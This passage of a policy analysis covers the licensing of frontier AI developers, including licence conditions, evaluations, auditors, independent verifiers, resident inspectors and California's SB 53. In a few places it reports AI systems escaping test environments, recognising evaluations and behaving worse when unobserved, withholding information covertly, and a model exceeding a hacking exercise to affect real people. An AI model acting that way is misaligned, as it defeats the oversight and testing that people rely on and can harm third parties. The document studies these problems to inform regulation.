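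Access rights offer a clearer boundary than the purpose of the work. A law could define internal deployment as beginning when a model can first change code outside its test environment, start a training run, or read customer or staff data. Each of these events leaves a dated entry in the company's permission records. A model that only answers researchers' questions would fall outside this definition, even if its advice shaped the whole research programme, so a legislator might add a limit on the number of staff who use it or the hours it runs. Containment rules for test environments would have to apply from the first run, since models have already escaped from such environments.

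### Whether the state would be managing research

Critics object that officials who cap research computing, or approve each use of a new model, are deciding how science proceeds. This objection is stronger against some conditions than others. Requirements to report how much code AI writes, and rules against agents changing their own permissions, do not restrict the research. A nine-month delay affects which tools researchers may use, but not what they study. A cap on research computing restricts the research itself, and may stop harmless projects along with dangerous ones.

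Capping research at a share of each company's computing would also favor companies with more chips. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who goes by Roon online supports other parts of SB 27 but is worried about fractional limits on computing. If every company had to use 70% of its computing for customers, one with ten times as many chips could still do ten times as much research. A small laboratory with nothing to sell would have to find customers before it could do any research. A company could also raise its research limit by buying more chips and selling more AI, which would speed up the industry in another way.

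Supporters reply that regulators in other fields can stop dangerous work without choosing research topics. An official who reviews a drug trial asks whether it would be safe for the participants, not whether the drug is the most promising one to study. SB 27 would require the state to make findings and consider less burdensome options before it imposed a limit. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that a government could act maliciously or incompetently, and think their risk ceiling would be the option most vulnerable to this because it depends on subjective judgements. Fixed rules on dates and shares of computing give officials less discretion, but they are cruder.

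Slowing American research might also help China catch up. Lifland and colleagues answer that Chinese developers learn from American models and could steal American algorithms, so slower progress in the United States would leave them less to copy. This argument is strongest while Chinese developers depend on American advances. It would be much weaker if they automated their own research, and an American regulator could not inspect their records to find out whether they had.

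## Which licence conditions need model evaluations

Company records are enough to check a limit like Alder's 30%, but choosing the limit requires evidence about the models. Licence conditions fall into three kinds, which depend on model evaluations to different degrees. A company condition concerns the developer itself, including its locks, staff, contracts and records. A testing condition requires the developer to run evaluations and report them, whatever they show. A result condition depends on what the evaluations show. For example, a developer might be allowed to release a model only if testers concluded that it couldn't help a novice build a biological weapon.

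A rule is a company condition if the developer could comply with it even if nobody ever evaluated its models. The other two kinds differ in what happens if the evaluations come back alarming instead of reassuring, with everything else unchanged. Under a result condition, the developer would be in breach or have new duties, while under a testing condition it would still comply as long as it reported the bad results.

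A developer's duty to follow its own frontier AI framework can depend on model evaluations, even though it looks like a condition on the company because an auditor compares what the company did with what it promised. Under the July 2026 U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the framework must explain how the developer sets risk thresholds, checks each model against them and uses the results to decide on release and internal use. If the framework promises extra safeguards above a threshold, a test result above it means the developer must add them. To check compliance, the auditor needs to read the test results but doesn't need to repeat the tests.

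### Conditions in current laws and bills

The table classifies eleven duties. Most come from laws or bills that would not license developers, but a legislator could make any of them a licence condition.

| Duty | Law or bill | Kind | What an official would look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect unreleased model weights as the framework describes | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Company | Servers, access logs, penetration tests |
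| Register, and name the main owners | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Company | The filing and the share register |
| Hire an auditor each year that has no financial interest in the developer | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Company | The contract and both parties' accounts |
| Run an anonymous channel for employees' warnings | California, SB 53 | Company | The channel and its records |
| Publish the results of each catastrophic-risk assessment when releasing a model | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Testing | Whether the report is complete and truthful |
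| Send the government regular summaries of risks from internal use | SB 53 and FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Testing | Whether the summary arrived and matches the records |
| Take part in federal testing before a model enters commerce | AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Testing | Whether the developer cooperated |
| Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Result | The evaluation of the model |
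| Meet the government's safety standards for models | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Result | Tests against the standards |
| Achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" | FRONTIER Act, July 2026, very large developers | Result | An IVO's judgement of benefits and risks |
| Stop using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, if ordered to | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Result | The evidence of danger |

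Hashim and colleagues rank two bills as the strongest and most comprehensive so far, and both depend on result conditions. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Testing conditions are easier to satisfy, and sometimes too easy. Under the federal blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, the government must evaluate each model before release but cannot block its release. If the evaluators miss their deadline, the developer may still release the model, so the condition has little effect unless the agency has enough staff to evaluate every model on time.

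A testing condition can still help legislators later. Ziosi and her colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench ineffective rules but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence that a state can later use to write stricter rules.

### The case for a licence without result conditions

The argument for leaving out result conditions has three premises: that facts about an organisation are easier to observe than facts about a model, that facts about the organisation affect the risk of a catastrophe, and that they are enough for an official to decide whether to let the developer operate.

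The weak form of the second premise is easy to support. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's biological filters were off for eleven months on its contractor platforms. During that time, anyone with access could get more dangerous help from the same models than with the filters on. It is harder to say how much rules about organisations reduce accidents overall.

The first premise is right as a comparison, but facts about companies can also be hard to see, as the missing logs on those platforms showed. An outsider needs broad access to find such problems, and developers have sometimes granted it voluntarily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants, of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. The difficulties evaluators had with the models themselves are stronger support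 for the premise.

### What evaluations could establish in 2025 and 2026

METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and said it would have to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. But it saw the model misread subtle instructions and pursue poorly chosen measures of success, and judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

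For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. An evaluation like this is reliable only if the developer is honest and keeps good records, so a regulator that relies on evaluations also needs conditions on the company itself.

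Models can also recognise tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, May 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group 0.92. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that training the model o3 to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, cut the rate of such actions across their tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved more when the researchers removed those remarks. The fall therefore probably overstates how much the training would improve behaviour in real use.

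Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. METR (2026) considered the same problem in March when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's confidence was based partly on the fact that the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A regulator would not have this evidence when deciding whether to allow a model's release.

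Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives another reason for doubt. Developers publish their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and Cotra worries that talk of auditors "verifying" safety overstates what the science can currently support.

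Testing can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default. A licence that requires testing should therefore set containment rules for the testers too. The exercise also revealed a dangerous tendency that could not have been found by reviewing staff lists or board minutes.

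### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report assessed the risk that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe in high-stakes settings, such as Anthropic's own research. The company rated this risk low as of 15 July, up from very low in February. METR assessed Anthropic's argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

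The reviewers agreed with the risk rating as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

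METR's assessment is a problem for proposals to license developers using only facts about the company. METR was reassured mainly by the models' limited capability, but one of its main worries was the company's monitoring. An inspector who examined only the monitoring would have found that cause for worry and missed the main reason for reassurance. As models improve, limited capability will provide less reassurance, and safety will depend more on safeguards.

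Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not examine the monitoring systems. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments, and it expects different terms for future reviews.

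METR had much more access when it considered a separate danger, the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's previous report had rated the risk from automated research very low, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating.

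A result condition has to specify what decision follows from findings like these. Suppose a licence required extra safeguards once a model crossed the early-warning threshold. The developer could argue that a "plausible" crossing was not enough to trigger the duty, while the regulator could argue that waiting for certainty defeats the purpose of an early warning. Drafters could settle this in advance by making the duty apply whenever the assessor can't rule out a crossing, although some harmless models would then get safeguards they didn't need.

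### Whether facts about the company are enough

The third premise is the weakest. Suppose a second company matches Alder in its guards, directors, procedures and records, but only Alder's new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Both companies would get the same result on every company condition, however good the inspectors are. A regulator with no other evidence would have to treat both models as dangerous or both as harmless.

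Uncertainty about how dangerous the models are affects how strict licence conditions should be and makes them hard to relax. If two years pass without an accident, the regulator can't tell whether the conditions prevented one or the models were never dangerous. Evaluations could help the regulator tell which, for example by showing that a model failed at dangerous tasks even with its safeguards off.

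A well-run company might also be building something that no company should build. Suppose Alder plans a model that its own researchers don't expect to be able to control. It guards the data centre, documents every decision and follows its procedures exactly. Company conditions would make the project more orderly without giving anyone grounds to stop it. Congress could ban such projects, but officials would then need evidence about Alder's model to decide whether the ban covered it.

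Defenders of company conditions can reply that the evidence should inform rule-making rather than individual licensing decisions. Officials would study evaluations, incidents and academic research, write rules for the whole industry, and then send inspectors who would not have to judge any model. ARI similarly distinguishes compliance assurance, which examines whether a developer follows its published framework, from adequacy assurance, which examines whether that framework meets federal standards. Findings from adequacy assurance inform the next set of standards.

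With this reply, much of the argument still holds. An inspector can apply a security standard without knowing how officials chose it. But the standard would reflect the models that officials had studied when they wrote it, and developers would meanwhile be training new ones. ARI also thinks inspectors need test results to catch some breaches, such as a developer doing nothing after its model crossed a threshold. Inspectors can discover that nobody ran the evaluation by examining the company.

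### Setting the strictness without test results

A regulator could assume the worst about every developer above a certain size. Suppose strict conditions would cost Alder $600 million a year, 15% of its research budget. If its models are dangerous, the conditions would prevent an average of $6 billion in harm a year, and if the models are harmless, they would prevent nothing. The conditions are then worth their cost if the chance that the models are dangerous is above 10%:

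chance of danger × $6 billion > $600 million

If Alder's models turn out to be harmless, Alder wastes the whole $600 million every year, and so does every other company in the same position. The regulator has also implicitly estimated the danger, because it wouldn't impose the conditions if it thought there was only a 1% chance that the models were dangerous. Somebody still has to decide how bad the worst case is. If it is bad enough, the logical response is a ban, so assuming the worst doesn't tell a regulator which security level or staffing rule to choose.

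A more moderate approach is to tighten the conditions as a company grows, as the tiers of the FRONTIER Act partly do. If conditions cost 5% of research spending for a mid-sized developer and 15% for a large one, Alder's bill would rise from $100 million to $600 million as its research budget grew from $2 billion to $4 billion. If its models were harmless, it would pay six times as much because it had succeeded commercially. Smaller companies would at least avoid most of the expense. But danger may not rise smoothly with size. Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations that models' relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, so a developer could have a dangerous model well before it reached the strictest tier.

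A third approach puts the burden of proof on the developer rather than the regulator, so the developer would have to show that its model was safe before it could proceed. ARI proposes something like this for disputes, with the developer halting development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard is in question. The approach is still a result condition, because the developer would need evaluations to prove safety and an official would have to judge them.

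The cost of requiring permission depends on how much proof the regulator demands. If a harmless model would bring $5 billion in benefits a year and the proof takes six months, the delay costs about $2.5 billion. If nobody knows how to provide the proof, the public never gets the model. On the evidence in METR's October review, a regulator that demanded confidence that Anthropic's models were not misaligned would have had to refuse permission, even though METR's best guess was that the risk was low.

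### "Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation"

The IVO assessments in the July text of the FRONTIER Act cover a company's framework, governance, risk-monitoring and safeguards. The IVO has to judge whether these achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", but the bill defines that phrase by reference to a model. Mitigation is acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

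The natural reading is a comparison of averages:

expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe

Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The safeguards would be acceptable if they kept the probability of that catastrophe below 2%. Now suppose the probability is 3% at Alder but 0.1% at its twin, because the twin's model is much less capable of doing harm. The IVO would have to find Alder's arrangements inadequate and its twin's adequate, even though the two companies are run identically.

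Other clauses confirm that the drafters expected this. An organisation applying to become an IVO must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use, including those for judging governance. Once it is operating, it must send a further report within seven days if it determines that "emergent model capabilities" have invalidated an earlier favourable finding. A developer could therefore lose its favourable assessment even if its policies and staff had not changed.

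Under this definition, if the model's benefits doubled to $40 billion, the acceptable probability of catastrophe would double to 4%, so a more useful model would be allowed to be more dangerous. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The comparison leaves out smaller harms, but the definition sets no similar minimum for benefits. Because it compares total risk with total benefit, a developer whose model passed could also refuse a cheap precaution that would halve the remaining risk. British workplace safety law instead requires employers to keep reducing a risk until the cost of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

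When a developer falls short, it must tell the IVO within 14 days what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is adequate. The developer must include the IVO's opinion in a report to the Under Secretary for AI Security within 30 days of receiving the assessment. The bill penalizes very large developers that fail to hire an IVO, give it access or file the reports, but its penalty provisions don't mention inadequate safeguards. The Under Secretary's regulations could fill this gap, since they must address when corrective action is mandatory. If the shortfall poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the IVO must refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who may restrict the model.

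Congress could keep the IVO's work closer to a review of the company by having it check only compliance with fixed rules. ARI would permanently leave it to the government to judge adequacy, even if a strong market in private assessors developed. Officials would then have to weigh the model's dangers themselves, using the same uncertain evaluations.

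## Auditors, inspectors and self-regulatory bodies

Somebody has to check that a developer meets its licence conditions, whether they concern physical security or model test results. American proposals would give this work to private auditors, licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs), government evaluators stationed inside the company, or an industry body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American securities firms. Any of these could suffer from regulatory capture, in which overseers come to serve the interests of the industry they oversee.

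| Checker | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it sees | Who gets the findings | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditor (FRONTIER Act, July 2026) | The developer | The developer | Records, staff and systems, under the developer's security rules | The developer, which sends officials a redacted report | Court action if the developer broke its framework |
| IVO (same bill) | The developer, from those the government has licensed | Probably the developer | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The Under Secretary for AI Security and the developer, at the same time | Recommended fixes, or referral for an emergency order |
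| Evaluator inside the company (SAFE AI Act draft) | The government | The government, which could charge the industry fees | The company and its models, from the inside | The government | The Secretary of Commerce can block a release |
| Industry body (a 2026 design based on FINRA) | The body hires its own examiners | Computing providers, through a levy | Developers' practices from data selection to monitoring after release | The body, then a supervising agency on appeal | Extra tests or monitoring, then fines or suspension by the agency |

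### Private auditors

Illinois has enacted the first law requiring large AI developers to have an annual outside audit, according to Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*. California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits, though Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

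The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let a large developer choose the firm that audits its compliance with its own framework. The auditor would need experience working with specialists in frontier model safety, but it wouldn't need a licence. Its fee couldn't depend on its findings. Under the House text, the auditor would also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

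The auditor couldn't punish anyone. But the bill requires developers to comply with their frameworks, so a report of a serious departure would give the US attorney general, or a participating state attorney general, evidence for a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Officials would learn less from a clean report, because the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework. The first report might have hardly any conduct to cover, because the deadline for hiring the auditor is the same as the deadline for publishing the framework.

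Even when its fee can't depend on results, an auditor still wants the client to hire it again next year. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron's accounts turned out to be false, and both firms collapsed. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients, requiring the lead partner on each audit to change every five years, and creating a board to inspect audit firms. The FRONTIER Act's audit clause has none of these rules, although its ban on financial interests between auditor and developer might limit some sales of other services. Even with inspections, many audits are poor. The board found significant deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, though it chose many of them because they looked risky.

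An experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, gives better evidence on who should pay auditors. Factories chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution when 59% actually did. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants reduced their pollution. An AI regulator could copy all three changes, but repeating an audit of a company's internal controls is harder than repeating a measurement at a chimney, and random assignment requires several competent audit firms.

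### Independent verification organisations

A very large developer would also need an IVO to judge whether its precautions were adequate, which the auditor doesn't do. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act still rely on IVOs.

Under the July text, an applicant for an IVO licence would have to show the Under Secretary that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were good enough. It would also have to disclose its funding sources and check its staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. But the developer would choose which licensed IVO to hire. The bill doesn't specify who pays the IVO, though the word "retain" suggests that the developer does. It has no ban on results-based fees for IVOs like the one for auditors, but the Under Secretary could add one through the rules on conflicts of interest.

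An IVO would have stronger rights inside the company than an auditor. It could ask for records, interviews or access to systems whenever its assessment or continuing monitoring required them. The developer could impose security rules only if they were "narrowly tailored" to protect its secrets, and the IVO would have to describe any significant limit on its access in its report. The IVO would send the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold an unfavorable one. Anthropic, by contrast, could have vetoed METR's October review. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a finding or after a serious incident.

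An IVO would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, starting when it concluded that the risk existed. It could therefore debate the evidence for three weeks after the first warning sign without missing the deadline. Congress could close this gap by requiring a preliminary warning as soon as an IVO began to investigate a possible imminent risk.

An IVO that missed serious failures could lose its licence, which gives it a reason to be strict with a paying client. The bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations could afford to assess a model that might cause billions of dollars in damage. But the protection leaves the loss of the licence as the main penalty for careless work, and a regulator might hesitate to revoke a licence if only two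 or three IVOs existed.

The market would be tiny, since *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the number of companies in the top tier at roughly five. An IVO with two equal-sized clients would lose half its income if one left, which creates a conflict of interest. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict, even with many more clients. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognises the agencies, but the companies that issue securities usually choose and pay them. According to the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis, Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that it had given its top rating in 2006. Congress later told the SEC to study having a board assign the agencies, but the SEC never adopted the idea. For AI, the Under Secretary could assign an IVO to each developer and pay it from a common fund.

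Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers licensed IVOs to technical standards written into law because IVOs can adapt as models and best practices change. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article about the June draft, argues that nobody yet has tests that can show a system is safe, that such tests are needed quickly, and that several IVOs trying different methods might be better at developing them than one agency.

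The Institute for Security and Technology draws the opposite conclusion from the size of the market. It says that with about five frontier developers to assess, the government could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Officials and private assessors both lack good tests, and independent verification organizations competing for so few clients might compete on leniency as well as skill.

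IVOs would also take time to establish. A very large developer wouldn't have to hire one until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first IVO able to take on a client. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, the requirement would begin at least 18 months after the bill became law. It would never begin if no applicant qualified for a license.

### Officials inside the company

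The SAFE AI Act draft would station government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper, proposes similar teams of federal examiners with full access to facilities and models. They would review safeguards during each model's development and would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. The paper cites as one precedent the Defense Contract Management Agency, whose staff work inside weapons factories.

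The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally assigns at least two resident inspectors to each nuclear plant. The operator must give them a rent-free office and the same immediate access as regular employees, and its staff mustn't warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The inspectors work for the commission, so a plant can't choose or dismiss them, although it helps to pay for them through the industry fees that cover most of the commission's costs. The commission also limits how long an inspector stays at one plant, to keep inspectors from becoming too close to its managers.

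A resident inspector at an AI developer could read the permission records of AI agents, attend meetings about releases and ask staff to demonstrate a safeguard, none of which requires a model evaluation. For example, an inspector who had asked for a demonstration on Anthropic's contractor platforms might have discovered that the biological filters were off. Resident inspectors would also know about models before their release, which would solve the circular problem that Kwon and Casper described.

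Bank examiners have a mixed record. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank lost more than $6 billion on trades in London. Examiners can also find problems but fail to get them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had.

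Capture can be social as well as financial. After the 2008 crisis, an internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw. For a year after they leave, federal law bars senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised. An AI regulator could add a similar rule, rotate its evaluators between companies, and send a separate team to repeat some of their work. But each rotation would expose another official to a developer's secrets, and former evaluators would be valuable hires for that developer's competitors.

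### A FINRA for AI

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that most American broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or themselves) must join. It can examine, fine and expel them. The SEC supervises it, approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Google and the head of Google's AI laboratory, Demis Hassabis, have all supported something similar for AI.

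Thomas's design would require American developers to join the self-regulatory body if they have a model trained with 10^26 operations or more. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but couldn't vote on them. The supervising agency would control the threshold, because members might otherwise move it to suit themselves. Thomas would build this agency around the testing staff of CAISI, the federal AI standards centre, and keep it in the Commerce Department.

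The board is his main safeguard against capture. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, as at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. The members would elect the industry governors together, so no company would own a seat. Terms of more than four years would give governors some protection from political pressure, and only the board could remove them. Each new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. This requirement would help the board win the industry's respect but would also let developers keep out anyone they thought too strict.

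The body's technical staff would write the rules, and the agency would have to approve each one. If the body moved too slowly, the agency could set a deadline and then impose its own rule. A separate enforcement staff would audit developers, and models would have to pass safety evaluations before release or internal use. A developer that disputed a finding would first try to reach a settlement. After a formal decision, it could appeal to the board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court. The body would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, and leave large fines and the suspension of released models to the agency. Computing providers would fund the body through a levy, which would make it less dependent on any one developer.

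An essay for the Cato Institute acknowledges the appeal of this model but argues that such a body would be unlikely to stay independent of government. In 1934 Congress let the stock exchanges largely govern themselves. William O. Douglas, as chairman of the SEC, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. In 1975, after failures of self-regulation, Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change the exchanges' rules. The essay predicts that an AI body would likewise lose its independence and acquire the delays it was supposed to avoid.

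The US Constitution generally bars Congress from giving private organisations coercive power without public control. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI self-regulatory body that could keep a company's best model off the market would have comparable power.

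Thomas's design answers much of the constitutional objection by having the agency approve rules and hear appeals. But each of these steps takes time, which supports Cato's prediction. Thomas's best remaining argument is that a private body could pay the $1 million or so a year that a good AI engineer costs, while Congress doesn't let civil servants earn that much. This would be true even if the body's procedures became as slow as an agency's.

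Cato instead proposes smaller private bodies, each under an agency that already has expertise in its subject. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. These bodies would test models and develop standards, while federal agencies would keep the power to punish companies or block releases. CAISI would set a common minimum for evaluations.

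This division suits model evaluations better than conditions on the company. A developer has one board, one security team and one set of access logs, so several bodies might inspect the same things, or each might leave them to the others. It is also unclear which existing agency would oversee a body concerned with loss of control over AI. The essay acknowledges that companies might try to choose the most lenient body, and relies on the common minimum to prevent a race towards weaker standards.

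FINRA's record doesn't settle the argument. A review that FINRA commissioned found that FINRA had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford, who was running a $7 billion fraud, from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. FINRA didn't stop him, partly because staff thought the certificates he sold were outside their jurisdiction. But the SEC didn't take Stanford to court until 2009, though its staff had suspected him since 1997.

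### The first year of SB 53

California's SB 53 has much lighter checks than any of these designs. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), soon after the law passed, that it provided no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Events in 2026 supported the warning. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't apply to the escape of OpenAI's models in July, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that other developers quickly found similar incidents of their own after the escape, which nobody had discovered or disclosed before. A wider reporting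 duty would have helped with any incidents that developers knew about and kept quiet, but not with those they hadn't noticed, which somebody can find only by searching the companies' records.

Ziosi and her colleagues view the law more favourably in *Trust but Verify*, their November study of how California is carrying it out. They call the law a critical first step, but conclude that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating and assessing developers and must make sure officials receive enough information about serious incidents. Both are gaps in verification, which a state can't leave to the companies. California also has to decide how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and which incident reports deserve attention first. Ziosi and her colleagues expect these early decisions to shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

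### Staff and budgets

Congress allotted up to $10 million in 2024 to the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year, as LawAI notes, and put CAISI in charge of the IVOs. At $1 million per engineer, $100 million would pay for 100 engineers and leave nothing for computing or other staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2024 budget, by comparison, was more than $900 million.

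The July text doesn't mention CAISI and gives the work to the new Under Secretary. The single line that creates the office lets the Secretary of Commerce appoint the Under Secretary, whereas the department's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation. The bill authorises no budget for the office and gives it no special power to hire experts at higher salaries. Large developers would pay fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. The Under Secretary would still have to write three sets of regulations within 180 days.

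Critics reasonably expect such an office to be unprepared, although Congress could add money and hiring powers before passing the bill. Using CAISI instead would avoid building an office from nothing, but it too had recently lost experts, including Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback. In June, the House science committee advanced a separate bill that would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

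Regulators, developers and outside assessors recruit from the same small group of people. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, Tino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, Dean Ball has joined OpenAI and Michael Chen has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Such moves can bring a regulator expertise it would otherwise lack, and they don't show that anyone's judgement was biased.

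Hiring a regulator's former staff can give a company inside information. The accounting firm KPMG hired staff from the board that inspected its audits and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to examine. KPMG employees then improved the files before the inspectors saw them. In 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on training exams. A waiting period between jobs reduces the risk, but if it is too long, experts may refuse to work for the regulator.

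Ties outside the AI industry could also bias evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to be independent only of the AI industry. An IVO that relied on grants from a foundation with strong views on AI could therefore get a licence, although it would have to tell the Under Secretary where its money came from.

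## Whether organisational rules reduce accidents: evidence from other industries

Independent inspectors achieve little if the rules they enforce don't make companies safer. Food, chemical, nuclear and aviation companies have worked under organisational rules for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. The evidence is fairly good for common harms such as chemical releases and workplace injuries. The evidence on rare disasters, which worry AI legislators most, comes largely from investigations into what went wrong.

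### Making companies plan for their own risks

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes three ways to regulate a hazardous activity. A government can prescribe equipment or procedures, or it can set a result that companies must achieve. Under management-based regulation, it makes each company study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and keep records. California's SB 53 largely takes this third approach, since it makes large developers write and follow their own frameworks.

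The best type of rule depends on what officials can easily find out. If they can measure the harm, as with smoke from a chimney, they can set a limit and let each company decide how to meet it. If companies are alike and their technology changes slowly, officials can prescribe the equipment. Management-based regulation makes most sense when neither is true, because companies know their own operations better than officials do. This is the case for frontier AI, where evaluations measure danger poorly and training methods keep changing. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for management-based regulation of AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*, on the ground that fixed barriers are unrealistic.

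Under this approach, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge, a company has little reason to record a hazard that would be expensive to fix and that inspectors would never notice. Yet its inside knowledge would be most useful for these hazards.

In the late 1990s the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat processing plants to identify the points where contamination could be controlled, set a limit for each and record whether they kept to it. The department then found 10 to 60% less *Salmonella*, depending on the product. Nationally, illnesses from seven kinds of bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. But these figures only compare before and after, with no unregulated plants to show what would have happened without the rules.

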